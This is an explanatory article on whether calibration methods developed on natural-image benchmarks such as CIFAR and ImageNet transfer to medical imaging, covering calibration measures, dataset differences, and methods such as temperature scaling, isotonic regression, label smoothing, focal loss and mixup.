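# Do calibration methods tuned on natural images transfer to medical imaging?

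## What calibration means, and how medical image data differ from natural images

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks that output a predicted class and a probability for every class. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and the observed frequencies. Researchers developed the standard methods for improving calibration using natural images, which are everyday photographs such as those in CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, including cats and birds) and ImageNet (more than a million pictures in a thousand classes). Medical imaging groups have since applied those methods to skin photographs, tissue slides, X-rays and CT scans, and they disagree about how well the methods transfer. They disagree partly because of the data and partly because the word "calibrated" covers several different conditions.

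Suppose a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions gives one of them an 80% probability of melanoma. A dermatologist deciding whether to remove the lesion needs to know how far to trust that figure. To test it, a pathologist could examine 100 lesions that received the same figure. If about 80 are melanomas, the model is well calibrated at that confidence level. If only 55 are, it is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident. No one can run this test on a single lesion, which either is or is not a melanoma, so calibration is a property of a model on a group of cases.

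### Three conditions under one name

The condition that most papers on neural networks use is top-label calibration. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, which is the largest of its class probabilities. Top-label calibration requires that, for every value p,

P(the prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, call this a simplified but more practical criterion. The full version applies to the model's entire list of probabilities. For example, among all images that received 60% nevus (an ordinary mole), 35% melanoma and 5% keratosis, the three diagnoses would have to occur in exactly those shares. This is nearly impossible to check because hardly any two images receive the same list.

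Class-wise calibration falls between the two. It requires that, for each class k, among the images to which the model gave probability p of k, a share p belongs to k, whether or not k was the predicted class. When there are only two classes, disease and no disease, this reduces to positive-class calibration, which is what the dermatologist was asking about. Among the images given a disease probability of p, a share p must have the disease.

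A model can pass the top-label test and fail the others. Suppose 100 lesions all receive the probabilities listed above, and the pathologist finds 60 nevi, 5 melanomas and 35 keratoses. The model predicts nevus with 60% confidence and is right 60 times, so its top-label calibration is perfect, but its melanoma probability is seven times too high.

Top-label calibration can also hide errors when there are only two classes, though less visibly. Suppose a model gives 100 lesions an 80% probability of melanoma, and 70 of them are melanomas. It gives another 100 lesions a 20% probability, and 10 of them are melanomas. For the second group, the model predicts "benign" with 80% confidence and is correct 90 times. The top-label test pools the two groups, so 160 of 200 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct and the model appears calibrated. But the melanoma probability is ten points too high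 in both groups. The errors cancel because the model is overconfident when it predicts melanoma and underconfident when it predicts benign. With two classes, positive-class calibration guarantees top-label calibration, but not the reverse.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram, the usual way to plot calibration, groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bin falls on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal show overconfidence, and bins above it show underconfidence. For positive-class calibration, the axes are the predicted probability of disease and the observed share of diseased cases. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a bin of three looks as reliable as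 a bin of three thousand. For this reason, *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a histogram of the predicted probabilities next to the diagram.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For n predictions in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, acc its share of correct predictions and conf its average confidence. Here are ten invented predictions from a two-class model, in two bins.

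| Bin | Confidences, correct predictions | Confidences, wrong predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin holds four of the ten predictions and the upper bin six, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. Confidence and accuracy therefore differ by 20 percentage points on average. ECE does not show that the lower bin is underconfident and the upper bin overconfident.

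If the two bins are merged, accuracy over all ten predictions is 0.70, average confidence is 0.78, and ECE drops to 0.08, although no prediction has changed. Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, list this cancellation among four drawbacks of ECE. The other three are that ECE depends on the number of bins, that it uses only the top class, and that overconfident networks concentrate their predictions in a few high-confidence bins, which then determine the result. Sambyal and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, including adaptive calibration error, which treats each class separately and sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Gao and colleagues used different numbers of bins within one study, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for lung CT. ECE also has statistical error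 on small test sets, which matters a good deal in medicine.

### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability that the model gave to the class that turned out to be true:

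NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(true class of image i)

On the ten predictions above, the Brier score is 0.503 and the NLL is 0.80. Lower is better for both, and a model that answered 50% every time would get 0.5 and 0.69. The model scores slightly worse than that despite its 70% accuracy, because of the two wrong answers it gave at 0.90 and 0.95, which account for about two thirds of the Brier total. NLL rises even more sharply with confident mistakes. If the model had given 0.999 instead of 0.95 on its last wrong answer, that case would have added 2.00 instead of 1.81 to the Brier sum, which is nearly the maximum, but 6.9 instead of 3.0 to the NLL sum.

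The Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Both cover something that ECE leaves out. The Brier score includes the probabilities of all classes (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*), so the misplaced melanoma probability in the nevus example would raise it. NLL exposes rare, extreme errors that ECE dilutes by averaging over bins. But both scores also reward a model for separating the classes, which makes them hard to use as evidence about calibration alone, because a better Brier score may come entirely from better separation.

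In an early benchmark of tissue images, *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) compared six networks at detecting tumour in small patches of lymph node. One network ranked third on accuracy (89.0%) but fifth on NLL (0.329), behind two less accurate networks. Poor calibration would explain the weak NLL, but so might poor ranking of the patches, since the same network had the lowest area under the ROC curve of the six. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

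### Calibration is separate from discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model tells the classes apart. For two classes, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher predicted probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated.

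A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell patients with a disease from those without it. In the CT arm of the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American study of heavy smokers, doctors confirmed cancer in 1,083 of 26,732 participants, or about 4%, according to *Early Detection of Lung Cancer in the NLST Dataset*. A model that gave every participant a 4% risk would have an ECE of almost zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless to a radiologist. Its Brier score would be about 0.08, far better than the coin's 0.5, but only because the disease is rare. Brier scores from a balanced photograph collection and a screening cohort are therefore not directly comparable.

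A network can also be underconfident. Gao and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 by combining two techniques that each reduce overconfidence. Its accuracy was 93.26%, practically the same as the 93.32% of an ordinarily trained network, but its ECE was 27.92%, compared with 3.60% for the ordinary network, because the two corrections together had made it far too unsure. Models can be recalibrated after training because their probabilities can be wrong while the ranking stays intact. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number and leaves every predicted class unchanged.

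### How medical image collections differ

Papers that find calibration methods behaving differently on medical images usually attribute this to the data. The differences below are possible explanations, but nobody has yet shown which of them are responsible. For example, when Gao and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to lung CT, the amount of data, class balance, kind of label and network design all changed at once. They varied only class balance separately. When they reduced the CIFAR-10 training classes so that the rarest had one hundredth as many images as the most common, the ECE of the ordinarily trained network rose from 3.60% to 20.20%. However, they kept the test set balanced, so the class shares also differed between training and testing. Hekler and colleagues note that they did not investigate the causes of their calibration findings.

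Size is the difference that authors mention most. ImageNet has over a million images, while Hekler and colleagues worked with a breast ultrasound set of 780. Small training sets let a network memorise its examples, and small calibration sets make any fitted correction unreliable. Several medical collections are larger than CIFAR-10, but a calibration estimate depends on the number of independent cases, which can be far below the number of images. The tissue benchmark Camelyon17-WILDS has 455,954 labelled patches, and *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports that they all come from ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. That is some 9,000 patches per slide, and patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner. The 224,316 chest X-rays of CheXpert come from 65,240 patients (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, *CheXpert*, 2019).

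Medical tasks also have few classes, often two. A two-class model's confidence in its prediction cannot fall below 50%, whereas a thousand-class model can be correct with a confidence of 20%, so the same ECE formula covers a different range of confidences. In chest X-rays, one patient can have several of the 14 labels at once, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a pacemaker, so "the top label" has no clear meaning. Researchers must measure calibration for each finding separately or collapse the labels, as Roschewitz and colleagues do into "no finding" and "disease".

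Class sizes in medical image datasets are usually very unequal. The skin collection HAM10000 has 6,705 nevi, 1,113 melanomas and 115 dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin nodules (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). In CheXpert, 2.44% of training studies are positive for pneumonia and 56.4% for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. With such imbalance, top-label ECE can be low even when predictions of the rare class are badly calibrated. In a hypothetical screening of 1,000 people, 40 have cancer. A model gives 980 people a 2% risk, and 30 of them have cancer. It gives the other 20 people a 90% risk, and 10 of them have cancer. Although half of the high-risk predictions are false, ECE is 0.018, which most authors would call good, because those 20 predictions carry only 2% of the weight.

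Still, class imbalance does not always distinguish medical from natural image datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues include a set of wildlife photographs with 182 very uneven classes, while Camelyon17-WILDS contains equal numbers of tumour and normal patches for each hospital and split (*WILDS*, 2020). A model that is well calibrated on that balanced mixture has learned a proportion of tumour that pathologists don't see in practice.

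Medical images can also be harder to label than natural images, where almost anyone can tell a cat from a bird. For the polyp collection MHIST, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021), in *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, asked seven pathologists to classify each image as a harmless growth or a precancerous one. Two pathologists agreed on average 72.9% of the time, and about 16.7% of the images split them four to three. The benchmark label is the majority vote, so a model can match expert opinion and still appear miscalibrated. If a model always predicts the majority's class and gives it a probability of 57% (four sevenths) on the images split four to three, its probabilities match the pathologists' votes exactly. But all those predictions count as correct on the benchmark, so the model would appear 43 percentage points underconfident on them.

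Chest X-ray labels are also uncertain because software extracts them from radiologists' written reports. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), the CheXpert rules marked 6.78% of training studies positive and 12.78% uncertain, so the prevalence is 6.78% if the uncertain studies count as negative and 19.56% if they count as positive. Irvin and colleagues tried both options, among others, and chose between them by AUROC, but counting the uncertain studies as positive nearly triples the frequency that calibrated probabilities must match. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two labelling tools on their reports and had a radiologist label 687 by hand. Of the pneumonia mentions that the tools marked uncertain, the radiologist agreed with 43% for one tool and 41% for the other. In HAM10000,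 the certainty of a label varies by source and diagnosis. Pathology confirmed 53.3% of the whole collection but only 1.2% of one sub-collection of 3,954 images, nearly all of them nevi, where doctors mostly relied on a mole staying unchanged over time. In lung CT, the diagnosis is firm because it is based on tissue, but it applies to the whole scan and does not identify the nodule, which Gao and colleagues suggest makes training harder.

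The last candidate is standardised acquisition. Hekler and colleagues argue that medical protocols produce very uniform images, so a model must find small changes in similar pictures rather than tell apart obviously different objects. Mammography fits this description best. Jeong, Vey and colleagues (2022), in *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)*, credit American quality rules and a common reporting system for how uniform their data are. Even so, EMBED includes six types of mammography machine, which Roschewitz and colleagues treat as separate domains. HAM10000 fits the description poorly, because doctors in Vienna and Queensland gathered it over 20 years with several devices, and some images are scanned photographic slides with colours corrected by hand. Images from one machine in one clinic may well be more uniform than web photographs, but images from two clinics can differ in ways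 that a network detects and a doctor overlooks.

The studies that follow mainly use these image collections. The ISIC archive is a growing public collection of skin images that added HAM10000 in 2018. PatchCamelyon comes from an earlier set of slides from two hospitals. It is still used with Camelyon17-WILDS to test calibration, most recently in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026). Only part of EMBED is public, and *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used 217,672 standard-view mammograms from it. The Cancer Imaging Archive lists 203,099 NLST image series, each a stack of slices, from 26,254 patients. Gao and colleagues used only 5,344 people, all of whom had had biopsies, and 606 had cancer.

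| Specialty | Dataset | Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | HAM10000 | Type of pigmented lesion | 10,015 | 7 |
| Skin | ISIC archive | Mainly melanoma or nevus | 13,786 (February 2018, before HAM10000) | Varies with the task |
| Tissue | PatchCamelyon | Tumour in a lymph-node patch | 327,680 | 2 |
| Tissue | Camelyon17-WILDS | Tumour in a lymph-node patch, five hospitals | 455,954 | 2 |
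| Tissue | MHIST | Harmless or precancerous colorectal polyp | 3,152 | 2 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Findings in the chest | 224,316 | 14 overlapping labels |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR | Findings in the chest | 377,110 | 14 overlapping labels |
| Mammography | EMBED | Breast density, or cancer | About 3.65 million | 4 for density, 2 for cancer |
| Lung CT | NLST | Lung cancer | 203,099 series | 2 |

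## How the calibration methods work and what they did on natural images

Calibration methods correct a classifier's probabilities either after training or during it. Recalibration adjusts a trained network's outputs without changing the network, using a calibration set of labelled cases held out of training. Calibration-aware training changes the loss, the labels or the images so that the network produces less extreme probabilities from the start. Both became standard practice through experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet, mostly between 2017 and 2021. Each method relies on an assumption about the data that may hold for photographs but not for X-rays, which could limit how well the method transfers.

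### Temperature scaling

For each image, a neural network computes one raw score per class, also known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the K scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before this step:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a higher T brings them closer together and a lower T spreads them apart. With two classes, only the difference d between the scores matters, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)). For d = 2.0, the confidence is 0.88 at T = 1, 0.79 at T = 1.5 and 0.92 at T = 0.8.

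Fitting T means finding the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set. Suppose the set held 100 predictions, all with a score difference of 2.0, and 79 of them were correct. NLL is lowest when confidence equals the share of correct predictions, here 79%, so T would be about 1.5. Real calibration sets contain many score differences, so T is a compromise. With two classes, the fitted T is the one at which the gaps between confidence and correctness, weighted by score difference, cancel out over the whole set. Overconfidence in one range can therefore offset underconfidence in another. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for calibration and found T in about ten optimisation steps, which took a fraction of a second.

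Temperature scaling divides the logits of every prediction by the same constant, T, on the assumption that they all need the same correction. This never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same, which is a large part of the method's appeal. For the same reason, it cannot move a binary prediction across 50%. A patient with a predicted disease probability of 55% will stay above 50% at any T, even if only 30% of such patients are ill.

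Temperature scaling has no effect on the melanoma model described earlier. The model's melanoma probabilities of 80% and 20% were both ten points too high, but its predictions at 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. The best T is therefore exactly 1, which leaves both errors unchanged.

Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, can correct this model's probabilities. It replaces the score z with a·z + b, where a and b are fitted. Here a = 1.10 and b = −0.67 would turn 80% into 70% and 20% into 10%. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. The offset b shifts all cases towards one class, which is also the kind of correction needed when prevalence changes.

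### Recalibration methods with more freedom

Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own multiplier and offset (vector scaling) and letting every class score influence every other (matrix scaling). On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 numbers using 5,000 calibration images, and it raised a 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. Vector scaling lowered the ECE to 1.32%, about the same as the 1.26% from temperature scaling, because the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". But CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class, so there may have been little for class-specific corrections to fix.

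Ensemble temperature scaling adds a small amount of flexibility. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2020 because, according to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), they considered temperature scaling economical with data but not expressive enough. The method takes a weighted average of three probability lists:

p′ = w₁ · softmax(z / T) + w₂ · softmax(z) + w₃ · (1/K)

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so there are three free parameters to fit. The last term gives every class an equal share, which caps confidence. With two classes and w₃ = 0.1, no probability can exceed 95%, however large the score difference, whereas temperature scaling lets confidence approach 100% at any T. Like temperature scaling, this method keeps the order of the classes, so it cannot move a two-class prediction across 50%. The last term also pulls probabilities towards equal class shares, which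 is a strange default for a disease that affects 4% of patients.

Isotonic regression makes a much weaker assumption, that cases with a higher score are at least as likely to be positive. It sorts the calibration cases by predicted probability and fits the non-decreasing step function f that minimises

Σᵢ (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Take six patients with predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of whom the second, fourth, fifth and sixth are ill. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both 50%. The first patient gets 0%, and the last three get 100%. The fit is perfect for these six, but the next patient with a score of 0.7 will also receive 100%, and if that patient is healthy the NLL is infinite.

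Each step of the function is an observed share, so its precision depends on how many cases fall on it. A share of 80% estimated from 25 cases has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 400 cases. Guo and colleagues fitted isotonic regression separately for each class, so the precision of their fits depends on the number of calibration images per class, and their results are consistent with this. The networks in the table are ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The number after each name is the number of layers.

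| Dataset and network | Calibration images per class | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 500 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.81% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 50 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 25 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.77% |
| Car models, ResNet-50 | about 21 | 4.30% | 2.35% | 4.29% |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | about 14 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 5.22% |

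Isotonic regression matched temperature scaling only where it had 500 images per class. The number of classes also changes with the number of images per class in these rows, so their effects cannot be separated. On a two-class task, sorting film reviews into positive and negative, isotonic regression reached a calibration error of 1.65% with 872 calibration cases, against 1.84% for temperature scaling. Many medical tasks have two classes, so the poor results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are not a good reason to rule out isotonic regression for them.

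Isotonic regression can also move a binary prediction across 50%, which is useful when the model favours one class and harmful when the fit is noisy. Guo and colleagues found that the binning methods they tested, including isotonic regression, tended to change predicted classes and reduce accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues used two variants, one that keeps the predicted class and another that fits one curve per class and combines the result with ensemble temperature scaling.

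Spline calibration, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2021, lies between these extremes. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence, keeps a running count of correct predictions along the list, and fits a smooth curve made of a few cubic pieces to that count. The slope of the curve at any point is the share of correct predictions there, which becomes the new probability. The method assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. The curve can follow a bend that a single temperature cannot, and it needs fewer cases than a free step function because the estimate at each point also uses neighbouring cases.

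Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that methods correcting one class's probability at a time, such as splines and isotonic regression, may produce probabilities that no longer add up to 1. Rescaling them to fix this can undo part of the correction. With two classes, fitting the disease probability and setting the other to 1 minus that value avoids the problem.

### Calibration-aware training

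Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which is the NLL of the training images. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence, and the loss reaches zero only when every confidence is 100%. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that the test NLL rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and traces the rise in NLL entirely to misclassified test images, because the network became more confident about everything, including its mistakes. The four methods below all weaken the push towards 100% confidence.

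Label smoothing changes the labels. If y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the network trains instead on

y′_k = (1 − α) · y_k + α / K

With two classes and a label smoothing strength α of 0.05, the target is 0.975 for the true class and 0.025 for the other. The loss on a single image is then lowest when the true class's score is 3.7 higher than the other's. Without smoothing, the loss would keep falling as that difference grew. On ImageNet, with α = 0.1, the target is about 0.9 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999, so smoothing does little more than cap the model's confidence.

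With two classes, the same formula pulls every probability towards 50%. In a group of images of which 1% show cancer, the average target for cancer is 0.01 × 0.975 + 0.99 × 0.025 = 0.0345, so a network that fits its targets perfectly will predict a risk of about 3.5%. The result also depends on the version of the formula. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) spreads α over all classes, as above. Mukhoti and colleagues spread it only over the wrong classes, which makes the two targets 0.95 and 0.05 and raises the predicted risk to 5.9%. With 1,000 classes, the difference between the versions is negligible.

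Entropy regularisation leaves the labels alone and adds a term to the loss:

L = −log p(true class) − β · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Subtracting it lowers the loss for spread-out predictions, so the network learns to be less confident. This again assumes that equal probabilities are the natural default. β is usually set to 0.1.

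Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by a factor that shrinks as the network improves on it:

L = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

where p is the probability given to the true class. At γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. At γ = 3, an image whose true class already has a probability of 0.9 counts for 0.001 of its usual loss, and one at 0.3 for 0.343. Training therefore nearly stops pushing on images that the network classifies well. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that focal loss also acts like a form of entropy regularisation, and after tests they chose γ = 5 for images whose true class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

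The true probabilities do not minimise focal loss. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved this for every γ above 0. They also proved that with two classes a network that minimises the loss is always underconfident, except where the true probabilities are 0%, 50% or 100%. If the minimising network states the probabilities q_k, the true ones are

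η_k = h(q_k) / Σⱼ h(qⱼ), with h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ (1 − v)^(γ−1) · v · log v]

From these formulas one can work out what a network would state in a two-class task if it minimised each loss exactly.

| True probability of disease | Cross-entropy | Entropy regularisation, β = 0.1 | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 22.2% | 21.5% | 41% |
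| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Focal loss distorts the probabilities most, but with two classes its distortion is the easiest to undo. A temperature of about 0.28 corrects both the 22% and the 41%, because the loss acts almost exactly like a temperature applied in the wrong direction. Label smoothing would need a temperature of 0.73 at a true risk of 1% and 0.93 at 20%, so no single temperature corrects both. With three classes, temperature scaling corrects focal loss less well, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues still found a large gap after applying it to simulated data.

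Real networks do not minimise their loss exactly on new images, because they memorise training examples. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that focal loss can improve calibration because memorisation makes a network overconfident, focal loss makes it underconfident, and at some γ the two errors cancel. Mukhoti and colleagues had already noted that the true probabilities do not minimise focal loss in general, but that they do when each image has one certain label. That condition is reasonable for a photograph of a cat, but not for a polyp on which seven pathologists split four to three.

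Mixup changes the images as well as the labels. It blends two random training images and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ · xᵢ + (1 − λ) · xⱼ and ỹ = λ · yᵢ + (1 − λ) · yⱼ

Mixup blends two images in a random proportion λ, whose distribution depends on a strength α. At a λ of 0.7, the network might see a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog, and its target is a soft label with the same shares. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested which part of mixup lowers confidence. When they blended the images but gave each blend the label of the nearer class, the calibration benefit disappeared, so the extra variety of images is not enough without the soft labels.

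Mixup assumes that an image halfway between two others deserves a label halfway between theirs. Thulasidasan and colleagues note that this assumption fails when a blend resembles a real image of some class but carries a different label, which becomes more likely at high α. A blend of a cat and a lorry looks like neither, but a blend of two moles might look like a third, real mole.

### The original results on CIFAR and ImageNet

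In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were overconfident, unlike older ones. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the five-layer LeNet, a far less accurate design from 1998. Calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which standardises the values inside a network during training), or reduced the penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these changes were the cause. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to below 2.5% for most of their image models. They assumed throughout that the training, calibration and test images came from the same source.

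Later studies compared calibration-aware training with ordinary training, and some also compared it with temperature scaling. All figures in the next table are ECE on held-out images. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and Inception-v4 is another convolutional network.

| Study | Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Mixup | Ordinary training plus temperature scaling |
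|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.4% | – | – | 2.1% |
| Müller and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 3.5% | – | – | 2.2% |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.3% | 8.9% | – | 1.9% | – |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4.9% | 6.6% | – | 3.5% | – |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35% | 2.96% | 1.55% | – | 1.35% |
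| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 7.81% | 4.50% | – | 3.42% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32% | 15.23% | 1.76% | – | 5.48% |

Label smoothing reduced ECE sixfold for Müller and colleagues on CIFAR-100 but increased it for Thulasidasan and colleagues on the same dataset. Much of the difference comes from the networks trained without smoothing. Müller and colleagues' network had an ECE of 15.0%, so it had much more overconfidence to remove than Thulasidasan and colleagues' network, which had an ECE of 4.9%. Thulasidasan and colleagues also used twice the smoothing strength (0.1 against 0.05), so smoothing probably overcorrected. The Tiny-ImageNet row shows an overcorrection directly. Smoothing barely changed ECE, from 15.32% to 15.23%, but the best temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7, which shows that overconfidence had become equally large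 underconfidence.

Mixup can overshoot in the same way. At an α of 0.4, it lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 1.9% and raised accuracy by a percentage point. At an α of 1.0, the ECE was 10% because the network had become underconfident. Entropy regularisation, a comparison method in the same paper, raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 4.6%. On ImageNet, mixup calibrated one large network better than label smoothing did, but not a ResNet-50.

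Temperature scaling of an ordinary network did at least as well as label smoothing or focal loss alone in every available comparison except the one with focal loss on Tiny-ImageNet. With temperature scaling applied to every network, focal loss still did better than ordinary training on all three datasets, with an ECE of 0.95% against 1.35% on CIFAR-10, for example. Label smoothing did worse than ordinary training, with 1.67%. Mukhoti and colleagues chose each temperature by minimising ECE on the calibration images, which favours ECE over other measures.

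Their results on text also include a warning for medical use. On two-class film reviews, focal loss with γ = 3 raised the ECE from 7.37% to 16.05%. The best temperature was 0.5, so the network was underconfident, as the proof by Charoenphakdee and colleagues predicts for two classes. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 1.78%, compared with 2.62% for ordinary training. A team that uses focal loss on a two-class task therefore needs to recalibrate the network after training.

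Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best focal loss γ on CIFAR-10 was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. It rose to 3 when they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the images. Networks memorise more when they are larger or trained on less data, so they need more correction. On 30 other datasets, cross-entropy usually gave better calibration than focal loss. Good settings therefore depended on network size and data size even within natural images, and medical imaging differs from the CIFAR experiments in both.

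Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) then challenged the claim that more accurate networks are worse calibrated in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and its variants. Two recent non-convolutional families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, and they kept their advantage after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images.

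The amount of pretraining, meaning earlier training on another large collection, did not explain the advantage. For one ResNet design, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% with 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture was responsible, but did not test this directly. They also compared two models in a setting where a model can pass unclear images to a person at a fixed cost. The more accurate model had a lower total cost than the better calibrated one as long as it passed on no more than 70% of the images. Some later ImageNet models are underconfident, the opposite of the fault that Guo and colleagues described.

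### What studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Temperature scaling is still the default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents it as the simplest and most effective form of recalibration. Recent criticism concerns its single correction for all predictions. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, sorted predictions by confidence and measured the gap to accuracy along the ranking. With ordinary balanced data, the largest gaps were among the least confident predictions. With long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the images, they moved to the middle of the ranking. Their method makes the temperature depend on a prediction's rank q, which runs from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most:

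T = a · (1 − q) + b

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the least confident prediction gets a temperature of 1.5 and the most confident is unchanged. Only a and b need to be fitted, and the method beat temperature scaling and other recalibration methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. It preserves the predicted class, so it cannot move a prediction across 50% either.

Huang and colleagues cite about a dozen studies in which calibration-aware training failed to help, and they note that it requires retraining and can reduce accuracy. They also object that recalibration by NLL can overfit and leave a model miscalibrated. They propose a different objective, which gave lower calibration error on the standard benchmarks.

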